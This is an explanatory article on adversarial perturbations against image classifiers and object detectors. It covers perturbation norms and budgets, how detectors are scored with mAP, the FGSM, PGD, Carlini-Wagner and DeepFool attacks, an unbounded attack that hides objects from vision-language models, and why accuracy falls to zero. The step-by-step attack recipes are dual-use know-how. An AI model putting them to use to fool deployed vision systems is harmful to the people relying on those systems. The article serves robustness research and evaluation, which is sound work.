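# Unbounded and bounded adversarial perturbations: why accuracy collapses, and what perturbation budgets show about object detectors

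## Adversarial perturbations and how object detectors are scored

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a computer-vision model get that image wrong. The model may be a classifier, which gives the whole image one label, or an object detector, which draws a box around each object and labels it. To stress-test a model, researchers perturb every image in a test set and report the model's score on the perturbed images.

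How informative that score is depends on how much the attack may change the image. Without a limit, an attack can push the score of almost any model, even a good one, close to zero, because it can in effect replace the picture with a different one. A limit, known as the perturbation budget, makes the result informative, though detectors without a defense often collapse within very small budgets too. Interpreting these results requires knowing how the size of a perturbation is measured and how a detector's score is computed.

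### Images, losses and gradients

A model receives an image as a list of numbers. A color image of 300 by 300 pixels has 90,000 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 270,000 numbers. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. One step on the 0 to 255 scale is called a grey level, and it equals 1/255, or about 0.0039, on the 0 to 1 scale.

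A classifier turns this list into probabilities, one for each class. The loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss over many images, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

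Both jobs rely on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is another list of 270,000 numbers, one for each value in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes. If the entry for some red value is 0.2, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.002. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes every entry in one backward pass through the network, so the attacker doesn't have to test the values one at a time.

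### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Write x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, so that the attacked image is x + δ. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, state the attacker's problem as

max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, θ, y)

where L is the loss, θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the correct answer and Δ is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The usual way to fix Δ is to pick a norm, which is a rule for boiling δ down to one number, and to require that this number stay at or below a budget ε. Four norms turn up in the literature:

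- L0 is the number of values that change at all.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

They rank perturbations very differently. Here are three changes to a 300×300 color image, on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by one grey level | 270,000 | 1,059 | 2.04 | 0.0039 |
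| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 30×30 square goes from black to white | 2,700 | 2,700 | 52 | 1 |

A single altered value is as large a perturbation as the white square under L∞, and about 255 times larger than a faint change to the whole picture, but it is the smallest of the three under L2. An ε is therefore close to meaningless unless both the norm and the pixel scale are given. For example, an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale, while an L2 budget of 8 on the 0 to 1 scale is a different constraint.

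The pixel range also limits the size of a perturbation. In *LipSSD*, a paper on a detector built to resist perturbations, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) state that every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. Any valid image has to meet this condition, so even an attack with no other limit can change each value by at most 1. The L2 norm of a perturbation to a 300×300 color image therefore cannot exceed about 520.

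The figure of 520 also helps interpret L2 budgets, which are harder to picture than L∞ budgets. Dividing the L2 norm by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change per value, a kind of average that gives large changes extra weight. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, already reported distortion in this form. Lébé and colleagues attack 300×300 images from the Pascal VOC dataset with an L2 budget of 3. Each image has 270,000 values, and the square root of 270,000 is 519.6, so the budget works out to 3/519.6 = 0.0058, or about 1.5 grey levels per value.

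The same paper tests on driving scenes from the KITTI dataset at 1024×1024 pixels with a budget of 1. Each image has about 3.1 million values, the square root of which is 1,774, so the average change is 0.14 of a grey level. The two budgets differ by a factor of three, but the average change per value differs by a factor of ten. An 8-bit file could not store a change of 0.14 of a grey level to every value, because rounding would remove it. But the change need not be spread evenly, and an attack with the same L2 norm could move roughly one value in 48 by a full grey level and leave the rest unchanged.

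### Where adversarial examples came from

By 2013, spammers had been fooling learned filters for about a decade by padding their messages with innocent words. Szegedy and colleagues found that very small changes to an image could fool deep neural networks, though most people assumed that such changes would not affect the label of a correctly classified picture. The researchers searched for small changes that would produce a wrong label of their choosing, and found one for every sample they tried. One set of examples, for the image classifier AlexNet, had an average distortion of 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. In the examples they printed, the network labeled every altered picture an ostrich.

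Random noise of that size causes almost no errors, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, one of their networks got every training image wrong after perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and a standard deviation of 0.3 produced an error rate of 4.3%.

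A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that fits on the back of an envelope. Take a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the n input values. Move every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each move pushes the output the same way, so the total shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a 300×300 color image and a change of one grey level, that comes to 1,059 times the average weight. With random signs the pushes mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size the typical shift is only about twice a single weight. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is one grey level in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and showed that a change of one grey level per value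 was enough to flip the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. (They give this ε as 0.007, not 0.0039, because GoogLeNet converts pixels to a range of its own. Pixel scales have been a trap from the start.)

The arithmetic is right for linear models but has held up less well as an account of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by computing where, along a line through the input, a network switches from one linear function to another. An image and its attacked version lay in different linear pieces, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The inventors' explanation of why the attack works is therefore at best incomplete.

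### What the attacker knows

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack that can use them is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and can at most send images to the model and see its outputs. A grey-box attack falls between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameter values.

Black-box attackers don't have the target model's gradient, so they often compute the perturbation on a model they do have, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six small digit classifiers. Perturbations that fooled their own model every time caused errors in the other models at rates from 2% to 87%. Transfer also depended on direction, with rates of 6.6% one way and 20.3% the other between two networks that differed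 only in width. White-box attacks are the harder test because a model may survive a transferred perturbation only because the attacker chose a poor surrogate.

### From an image to a list of boxes

A classifier gives one answer per image. A detector gives a list, and producing it takes several steps. The Single Shot MultiBox Detector, or SSD, is a good one to follow because its steps are simple and because much of the robustness literature attacks it. Liu, Anguelov and colleagues (2015), in *SSD*, describe a version for 300×300 images that works like this:

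1. The network lays six grids over the image, from fine to coarse, and places four or six default boxes of various shapes at each grid cell. That makes 8,732 candidate boxes, the same ones for every image.
2. For each candidate it computes a score for every class, plus one for "background", and four corrections to the box's position and size. With the 20 classes of Pascal VOC that is 25 numbers per box, some 218,000 in all.
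3. It discards every candidate whose confidence for a class is below 0.01.
4. It removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, and keeps at most the 200 most confident boxes.

Non-maximum suppression is a short loop that runs separately for each class. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount (0.45 here, on a measure explained below), then repeats with the next most confident remaining box. SSD needs this step because its training rewards high scores for every default box that covers an object well, so a single dog may produce a dozen high-scoring boxes. The loop cannot distinguish a duplicate from a second dog standing close behind the first.

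Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. Some detectors, including several in the YOLO family, compute a separate objectness score, the probability that a box contains any object. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that DETR and its relatives, which use the transformer architecture, predict their final boxes directly, without non-maximum suppression. The training loss usually combines a term for the class, a term for the box position and, where the detector has one, a term for objectness, and an attacker can target any of these terms.

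### From boxes to a score

A predicted box must overlap the true box enough to count as correct. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for a perfect match. The Pascal VOC challenge, a yearly competition whose rules shaped the field, required an IoU above 0.5. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still pass. To reach 0.95, the shift can be at most about 2.6% of the width.

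*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, sets out the rest of the procedure. For each class, the evaluation sorts all detections in the test set by confidence and goes down the list, matching each to a true object. A true object can be matched only once, so five boxes on one dog count as one correct detection and four false ones. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all true objects found so far. Average precision, or AP, is the area under the precision-recall curve.

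Suppose the test set contains two dogs, and the detector returns three boxes, which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right. After the first box, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After the third, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. AP, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83. With the same three boxes, AP would have been 1 if the wrong box had come last and 0.67 if it had come first (the usual method gives each recall level the best precision available at that level or beyond). AP therefore depends on how the detector ranks its boxes as well as on which objects it finds, so an attack can lower AP by changing the order of the confidences even when the detector still finds every object.

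Older papers compute the area more coarsely. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the classic method, which averages the precision at eleven recall levels from 0 to 1. For the two dogs, this gives 0.85. The VOC organizers dropped the method in 2010 because it could not distinguish between methods with low AP. This limitation matters when comparing detectors under attack, because their AP is normally low.

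Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. Papers usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100, but it is not a percentage of any count, so an mAP of 40 does not mean that the detector found 40% of the objects.

Two versions of mAP are widely used. One applies the VOC rule, a single IoU threshold of 0.5, and is called mAP@50 or AP50. The other comes from COCO, a larger dataset of everyday scenes, and averages the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), COCO made this its main score because it rewards detectors that place their boxes more precisely. The names don't reliably show which version is meant. Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for the average over thresholds, while Lébé and colleagues report mAP@50.

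A detector's score at a threshold of 0.5 can be much higher than its COCO average. Without any attack, the best 300×300 version of SSD in the paper by Liu and colleagues scores 43.1 on COCO at 0.5 and 25.1 on the COCO average. The same design trained on Pascal VOC scores 77.2 at 0.5 on that dataset's 2007 test images. An mAP of 25 under attack could therefore mean that the attack severely degraded the detector or barely affected it, depending on the dataset and the threshold.

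## How attacks search with and without a size limit

Most white-box attacks rely on the same gradient and differ mainly in how they treat the perturbation's size. A bounded attack fixes a budget and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. A minimum-distance attack has no budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. An unconstrained attack raises the loss and ignores size. A small change can turn one search into another, but their results mean quite different things.

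A toy classifier illustrates the differences. Its images have two pixel values, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and it computes the score s = 3a + 4b − 2.5. A positive score means "cat" and anything else means "not cat". The image (0.5, 0.5) shows a cat and scores 1, so the classifier gets it right. An attack has to lower that score to 0 or below.

### Bounded attacks

A bounded attack maximizes L(x + δ, θ, y) over all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

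x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient. Every value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, because an L∞ budget lets every value change by up to ε and a smaller change gains nothing.

In the toy example, lowering either value lowers the cat score, so both values drop by ε and the score falls by 7ε. The score is 0.3 at ε = 0.1, which still gives the right answer, but −0.4 at ε = 0.2, which gives the wrong one. No other perturbation within the same budget lowers the score more, because the method is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

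In a deep network, the gradient at x describes the loss only near x, and one long step can overshoot the worst point or miss it entirely. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

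where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted set. In practice the loop runs like this:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that now lies more than ε from its original. (For an L2 budget, shrink the whole perturbation until its norm is ε.)
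4. Clip every value to the valid pixel range.
5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of iterations.

With a budget of 8 grey levels and a step of 2, a pixel value of 100 that keeps rising goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and then stays there. A value of 250 stops at 255, the maximum for a pixel. Clipping never breaks the budget, because it can only bring a value closer to the original.

*Corrupting Attention* (2026), an attack on transformer-based detectors, uses this budget and step size with 10 iterations. Ten steps of 2 grey levels add up to 20, so the search has time to reach the edge of the budget and change its mind about some pixels. The COCO mAP of the detector DETR-R50 fell from 42.1 to 0.97. (The loss in that attack is specific to transformers. Losses designed for detectors come later.)

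Step 1 uses a random start because a search that only climbs can get stuck on a local peak. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but with very similar losses, so the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations than PGD.

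The conjecture has held up only in part. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), Brendel, Rauber and colleagues tested another gradient-based attack at the same budgets as PGD. The two attacks left nearly the same accuracy on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, 57.0% and 57.1%, but on his MNIST model PGD left 60.1% and the new attack left 49.1%. Accuracy under a bounded attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better search can only lower that limit.

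### Minimum-distance attacks

A minimum-distance attack swaps the objective and the constraint. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the problem as

minimize ‖δ‖ such that the model mislabels x + δ and every value of x + δ is valid

The trouble is that "the model mislabels x + δ" is either true or false, and gradient descent can't follow a yes-or-no condition. Szegedy and colleagues had already dealt with this in 2013 by adding the loss to the objective as a penalty. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for a better penalty and settled on

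minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The function f compares logits, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The attacker picks a wrong class as the target, and f is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's logit. Once the target has the highest logit, f is zero and only the size term remains, so the search shrinks the perturbation until the label is about to flip back. An optional setting makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds the others by a chosen margin.

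The constant c sets the weight of progress towards an error relative to the size of the perturbation. In the toy example, f equals the cat score while that score is positive. A perturbation of length t in the best direction lowers the score by 5t, so the search minimizes t² + c · max(1 − 5t, 0). If c is 0.04, the minimum is at t = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. At c = 0.08, the minimum reaches the boundary at t = 0.2, and it stays there for any larger c.

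A large c would therefore be harmless if the search always found the true minimum, but on a real network it often doesn't. Carlini and Wagner explain that a large c makes the first steps greedy, reducing the error without regard to distance, so the search ends at a needlessly large perturbation. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, which makes the attack slow. Their tests of different penalties used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 gradient steps.

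Attacks must also keep pixel values within the valid range, but clipping them after every step interferes with optimizers that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead write each attacked pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and search over w. They then round to whole grey levels and, if rounding makes the attack fail, repair it by changing one value at a time.

The attack fooled the classifier Inception v3 on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs tested, with an average L2 distance of 0.32. In an image of 299×299 pixels, changing one value in 40 by a single grey level would give the same distance.

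DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), does without the constant c. It starts from the fact that the nearest point on a flat boundary has an exact formula. For a linear score s with weights w, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ = −s · w / ‖w‖₂²

For the toy classifier that gives (−0.12, −0.16), with a length of 0.2, and the attack is over in one step. The boundaries of a real network curve, so DeepFool works by successive approximation:

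1. Treat the network as linear around the current image.
2. Compute the distance to the boundary with each other class and pick the nearest.
3. Jump to where that boundary would be if the network really were linear.
4. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new point.

The jumps tend to land on the boundary itself, so a final 2% enlargement pushes the image across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but its average perturbation on GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which was built for L∞ rather than L2 and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them. Carlini and Wagner's later attack did better than DeepFool on Inception v3, with an average distance of 0.32 against DeepFool's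 0.91.

Newer searches have overtaken Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, and neither is among the seven minimum-distance attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled for their 2026 benchmark. One of the seven is a version of PGD whose budget shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. The attack by Brendel and colleagues starts at a real image of another class, finds the boundary between that image and the original, and follows it towards the original. On Mądry's MNIST model, this gave a median L2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. Finding an adversarial image proves that an error exists at that distance from the original, but there may be a closer one.

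### Unconstrained attacks

An unconstrained attack maximizes L(x + δ, θ, y) with no condition except that the pixels stay valid. The easiest way to build one is to delete step 3, the projection, from PGD.

In the toy example, both values then fall until they reach 0, where the score is −2.5 and the L2 distance is 0.71. The search crosses the boundary at a distance of about 0.2 but continues because a confident error has a higher loss than a marginal one and the objective does not penalize distance. Real images also have a pixel range wide enough that some allowed perturbation almost always causes an error.

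Deleting the projection doesn't always remove the limit. Ten steps of 2 grey levels can change a pixel value by at most 20, so an attack with those settings has an L∞ budget of 20/255 even if no one states it. The pixel range becomes the limit only if the steps are numerous or large enough.

### What each search produces

| Attack on the toy image | Result | Result over a whole test set |
|---|---|---|
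| Bounded, L∞ budget of 0.1 | Still correct | Accuracy or mAP at that budget |
| Bounded, L∞ budget of 0.2 | Wrong | Accuracy or mAP at that budget |
| Minimum-distance, L2 | Wrong at a distance of 0.2 | A distance for every image |
| Unconstrained | Wrong | Accuracy or mAP with no stated cost |

The distances from a single run of a minimum-distance attack are enough to plot the whole score–budget curve, which shows accuracy against ε. Suppose the attack finds errors on five images at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. At a budget of 0.25, the model is still correct on three of the five, so accuracy is 60%. At 0.6, accuracy is 20%. Images that the model gets wrong without an attack have a distance of 0.

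A bounded attack gives one point on that curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gets the rest by running a binary search over ε for each image to find the smallest budget at which the attack works. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, reports accuracy at one budget and no distances, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets per model and draw straight lines between the results.

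By contrast, the success rate of a minimum-distance attack is a very poor measure of a model's robustness. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful "no matter how much change was required", so their 100% success rates would be the same for a fragile model and a fairly sturdy one. The useful result is the distance, which measures how much the attack had to change the input. For a detector, the attacker must also decide what counts as an error, since a list of boxes can be partly right.

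### Two meanings of "unbounded"

"Unbounded" can mean that an attack has no fixed budget, or that it ignores the perturbation's size. Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are unbounded only in the first sense, because they search for small perturbations.

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) shows how easily the two meanings are confused. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues attack machine-learning apps that help run mobile phone networks, such as one that detects radio interference. They classify the fast gradient sign method and PGD as "norm-bounded" and Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool as "norm-unbounded", which they describe as allowing "potentially larger and more noticeable perturbations". But a few lines later they correctly describe Carlini–Wagner as minimizing the perturbation and DeepFool as finding the smallest one that changes the label.

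The label is defensible because nothing caps the result of a minimum-distance attack, which may well return a large perturbation on an image that is hard to attack. But the label is misleading about the typical case, since these attacks are designed to find small perturbations. Dong and colleagues use clearer names. They call perturbations with a budget "constrained" and those that an attack makes as small as it can "optimized". In their scheme, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are both "optimized".

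If a paper reports that accuracy fell to zero under an "unbounded" attack, the reader needs to know whether the attack minimized the size of the perturbation or left it unconstrained. A minimum-distance attack should also produce a set of distances, which may show that tiny changes were enough, while an unconstrained attack may produce only the accuracy figure.

### When attacks without a budget give better images

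In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) found a case where removing the budget did not make the attacked images look worse. They attacked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to protect privacy by keeping the models from detecting an object in a chosen region. The attack lowers the attention that the model's image encoder gives to that region. It clips pixels to the range from 0 to 255 but sets no other limit on the perturbation's size and no penalty for it. It stops once the model no longer detects the object.

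They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet images and, for two of the models, compared it with versions that had an L∞ budget. Image quality here means structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images.

| Budget | BLIP2-T5: objects still detected | BLIP2-T5: SSIM | Instruct-BLIP: objects still detected | Instruct-BLIP: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 39.6% | 0.937 |
| 0.2 (51/255) | 12.2% | 0.804 | 7.9% | 0.638 |
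| None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 10.5% | 0.864 |

On both models, the attack without a budget kept the images closer to the originals than the attack with a budget of 0.2. On BLIP2-T5, it also hid more objects. The tighter budget of 20/255 kept the images closest to the originals but left far more objects visible to the model.

This is possible because a budget sets only the maximum size of a perturbation. A budget of 0.2 lets every value in the image change by up to 51 grey levels, easily enough to spoil it, and neither version of the attack is designed to preserve image quality. The final size depends on the path the search takes and when it stops. Here the search starts from the unaltered image and ends as soon as the object disappears from the detector's output, so the perturbation may be much smaller than the pixel range permits.

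Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute the difference to texture. Changes are easy to see in flat areas, such as a clear sky, and hard to see in busy ones, so a single cap for all pixels is too loose in flat areas and too tight in busy ones. The cap may stop a few useful pixels in a busy area from changing further, and the search may compensate by changing many more pixels elsewhere, including in flat areas. That would fit the numbers, though average scores alone can't confirm it.

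The result doesn't hold for all unconstrained attacks. The same paper tests a rival attack, PRM, with and without its usual limit. On the model LLaVA, removing the limit lowered the average SSIM from 0.986 to 0.670.

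## Why a classifier's accuracy falls to zero without a limit

A short proof that uses no facts about neural networks shows that a perfect attack with no size limit reduces almost any classifier to 0% accuracy. But the proof relies on very large perturbations, so it doesn't explain why many undefended networks fall to almost 0% at budgets of a few grey levels. Researchers still disagree about why this happens.

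### The robust accuracy curve

Let r(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest valid image that the model labels differently. For the toy classifier and its image (0.5, 0.5), r(x) is 0.2 in the L2 norm and 1/7, or about 0.14, in the L∞ norm. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) defines a model's robustness at a point in much the same way, and notes that the definition doesn't involve the correct label. Researchers can therefore estimate r(x) for unlabeled photographs.

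Accuracy does require the correct label. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have no wrongly labeled image within ε:

ρ(ε) = (correctly classified test images with r(x) > ε) / (all test images)

At ε = 0 this is the clean accuracy. Raising ε can only remove images from the count, because an image with r(x) = 0.2 stops counting once the budget reaches 0.2. The true curve therefore never rises. It reaches zero at the largest r(x) among the correctly classified images, which Scionis and colleagues use as the end of the curve when they compare attacks. A single image with an unusually large r(x) can move that endpoint a long way, while the budget that halves the accuracy depends on more typical images.

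Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting the whole curve because results at a single budget depend on which budget the researcher picked. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) argues for the same practice, using robust error (1 minus robust accuracy).

### Why the curve ends at zero

If a model gives at least two different labels within the pixel range, then for any test image x that it correctly labels y, there is a valid image z that it labels differently. Adding the perturbation δ = z − x turns x into z, so r(x) is at most the distance from x to z. That distance can't exceed 1 in the L∞ norm, or about 520 in the L2 norm for a 300×300 color image. With a budget that large, an attacker can make the model misclassify every test image, so accuracy is 0%.

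*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, points out that an attack with unlimited distortion should always succeed, if necessary by turning the input into a real example of another class. This is true even for a model that has never mislabeled a photograph, and it would be true for a person too. If an attack replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, a careful person will answer "dog", which the test counts as an error. The same reasoning covers attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, provided the model gives that label to at least one valid image.

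A score of 0% is worse than guessing. On a test with ten equally common classes, random guesses are right 10% of the time, and an attacker can't lower that figure because the guesses don't depend on the image. A working classifier bases its answer on the image, so an attacker who controls the image can make that answer wrong every time.

The exception is a constant classifier. If a model labels every image "cat", there is no image z with another label, so r(x) is infinite and the curve stays flat at the share of cats in the test set. With ten equally sized classes, that is 10% at every budget. At a large enough budget, this useless model has higher accuracy than every classifier whose output depends on the image.

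The test data usually set a much lower ceiling on r(x) than the pixel range does. If a model correctly labels some image from another class, r(x) can't exceed the distance to that image. Carlini and colleagues report that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim of higher median robustness on MNIST can't be right. Brendel and colleagues found a median of 1.15 on Mądry's MNIST model, far below that ceiling, even though the model was trained to resist attacks.

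### One grey picture for every image

On the 0 to 1 scale, no value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can therefore turn every image in the test set into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey picture a single label. If the label is "cat", every dog, car and ship in the test set is now an error, and only the cats can still count as correct. At most one class survives, which means at most 10% accuracy with ten equal classes and at most 0.1% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues use the grey picture to show that no defense can beat random guessing at this budget. (An 8-bit file has no value exactly halfway, so in practice the budget has to be 128 grey levels, not 127.5.)

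Accuracy on the surviving class is probably low too, because the attacker doesn't have to use the grey picture. A half-and-half blend of two images is always within 0.5 of both, since no pixel value can differ by more than 1 between them. The model therefore stays correct on a picture of a cat only if it also classifies as "cat" the blend of that picture with every other possible picture.

Blending also limits how robust a model can be at smaller budgets. If two images from different classes are a distance d apart, their midpoint is d/2 from each. The model can give the midpoint only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two images at a budget of d/2. If two MNIST digits with different labels are an L2 distance of 9 apart, at least one has an r(x) of at most 4.5, whatever the model.

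### The original label stays

The standard test keeps an image's original label no matter how much the attack changes the content, so it oddly marks a model wrong for not seeing a cat in a picture that is now blank grey. Carlini and colleagues explain that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes leave the true class the same. Large changes often alter the true class.

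The consequences depend on what counts as an adversarial example. Write f for the model's label, c for the correct label and x′ for the attacked image. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compare three definitions from earlier theory:

- **Prediction change:** the model's label changes, so f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- **Corrupted instance:** the model's label differs from the correct label of the original image, so f(x′) ≠ c(x).
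- **Error region:** the model's label differs from the correct label of the attacked image, so f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

For small perturbations the three nearly always agree, but they come apart when the content changes. Suppose that the original is a photograph of a cat and the model classified it correctly:

| Attacked image shows | Model answers | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
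|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cat, faintly perturbed | Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dog | Dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dog | Cat | No | No | Yes |

Robust accuracy uses the corrupted-instance definition, so the model loses a point for a right answer in the second row and keeps a point for a wrong answer in the third. Even a perfect classifier, which has no adversarial examples at any budget under the error-region definition, has a robust accuracy that falls to 0% as the budget grows.

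Using the error-region definition would require finding the correct label of every attacked image, and a uniformly grey image has none. Although the definition looks fairer at large budgets, researchers instead choose a budget small enough for the original label to remain true. This budget depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues say that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise with an L∞ norm of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most images in CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs, unrecognizable.

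Ordinary attacks can perturb an image enough to change its content. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, show what an attack called IAA did to a photograph of a dam at budgets of up to 0.12, or about 31 grey levels. As the budget grew, the model's label changed from "dam" to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble", and the final perturbation contained obvious bubble-like shapes. Someone who saw only the final image might find "bubble" a reasonable label, but the test would still count it as an error.

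### Why accuracy collapses much earlier

None of this explains why ordinary networks lose accuracy at tiny budgets. Brendel and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with an L∞ budget of 0.0006, about 0.15 of a grey level. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy to 37.0%, and PGD reduced it to 51.0%. Turning any image uniformly grey requires a budget more than 800 times as large.

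The linear argument by Goodfellow and colleagues offers one explanation, and adding a margin turns it into an estimate of the budget that an attack needs. Suppose that a linear model takes 270,000 values, that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the correct answer leads by a margin of 10. Ignore clipping at the ends of the pixel range. Moving every value by ε in the harmful direction gives

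shift = ε × 0.01 × 270,000 = 2,700ε

The shift reaches 10 when ε is 0.0037, or 0.94 of a grey level.

With random signs most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is tiny:

typical shift = 0.0037 × 0.01 × √270,000 ≈ 0.02

That is about 1/520 of the margin. For random signs to produce a typical shift of 10, every value would have to move by 1.9, almost twice the pixel range.

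Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar gap between noise and attacks in a deeper network. An ordinary network mislabeled 89.4% of MNIST digits under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.25. Training on digits with random noise of ±ε on each pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%. Training on attacked digits, known as adversarial training, lowered it to 17.9%. They attribute the weak effect of the noise to this cancellation.

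The example's result depends on the margin staying at 10 as the number of values grows. With the same weights and margin but only 2,700 values, as in a 30×30 color image, the attack would need a change of 94 grey levels. But if the margin grew in proportion to the number of values, a larger image would be no easier to attack. The arithmetic alone doesn't show which case applies to a trained network.

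A linear model can't keep its score constant around every training image and still give different images different answers. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network can, at least in principle, so its fragility must have something to do with training. The linear account explains how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why training produces networks that allow this.

### High-dimensional geometry

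Another explanation, which doesn't assume a linear classifier, is that any classifier with enough inputs is bound to be fragile. For example, suppose images are pure noise, with each value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and an image is "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The sum of n such values has a standard deviation of √(n/12). Dividing by √n gives the typical L2 distance to the border between the two classes, which is √(1/12), or 0.29, for any number of pixels. For 300×300 color images, the largest possible L2 distance between two images is 520, but a typical noise image is only 0.29 from the other class, or about 0.14 of a grey level per value.

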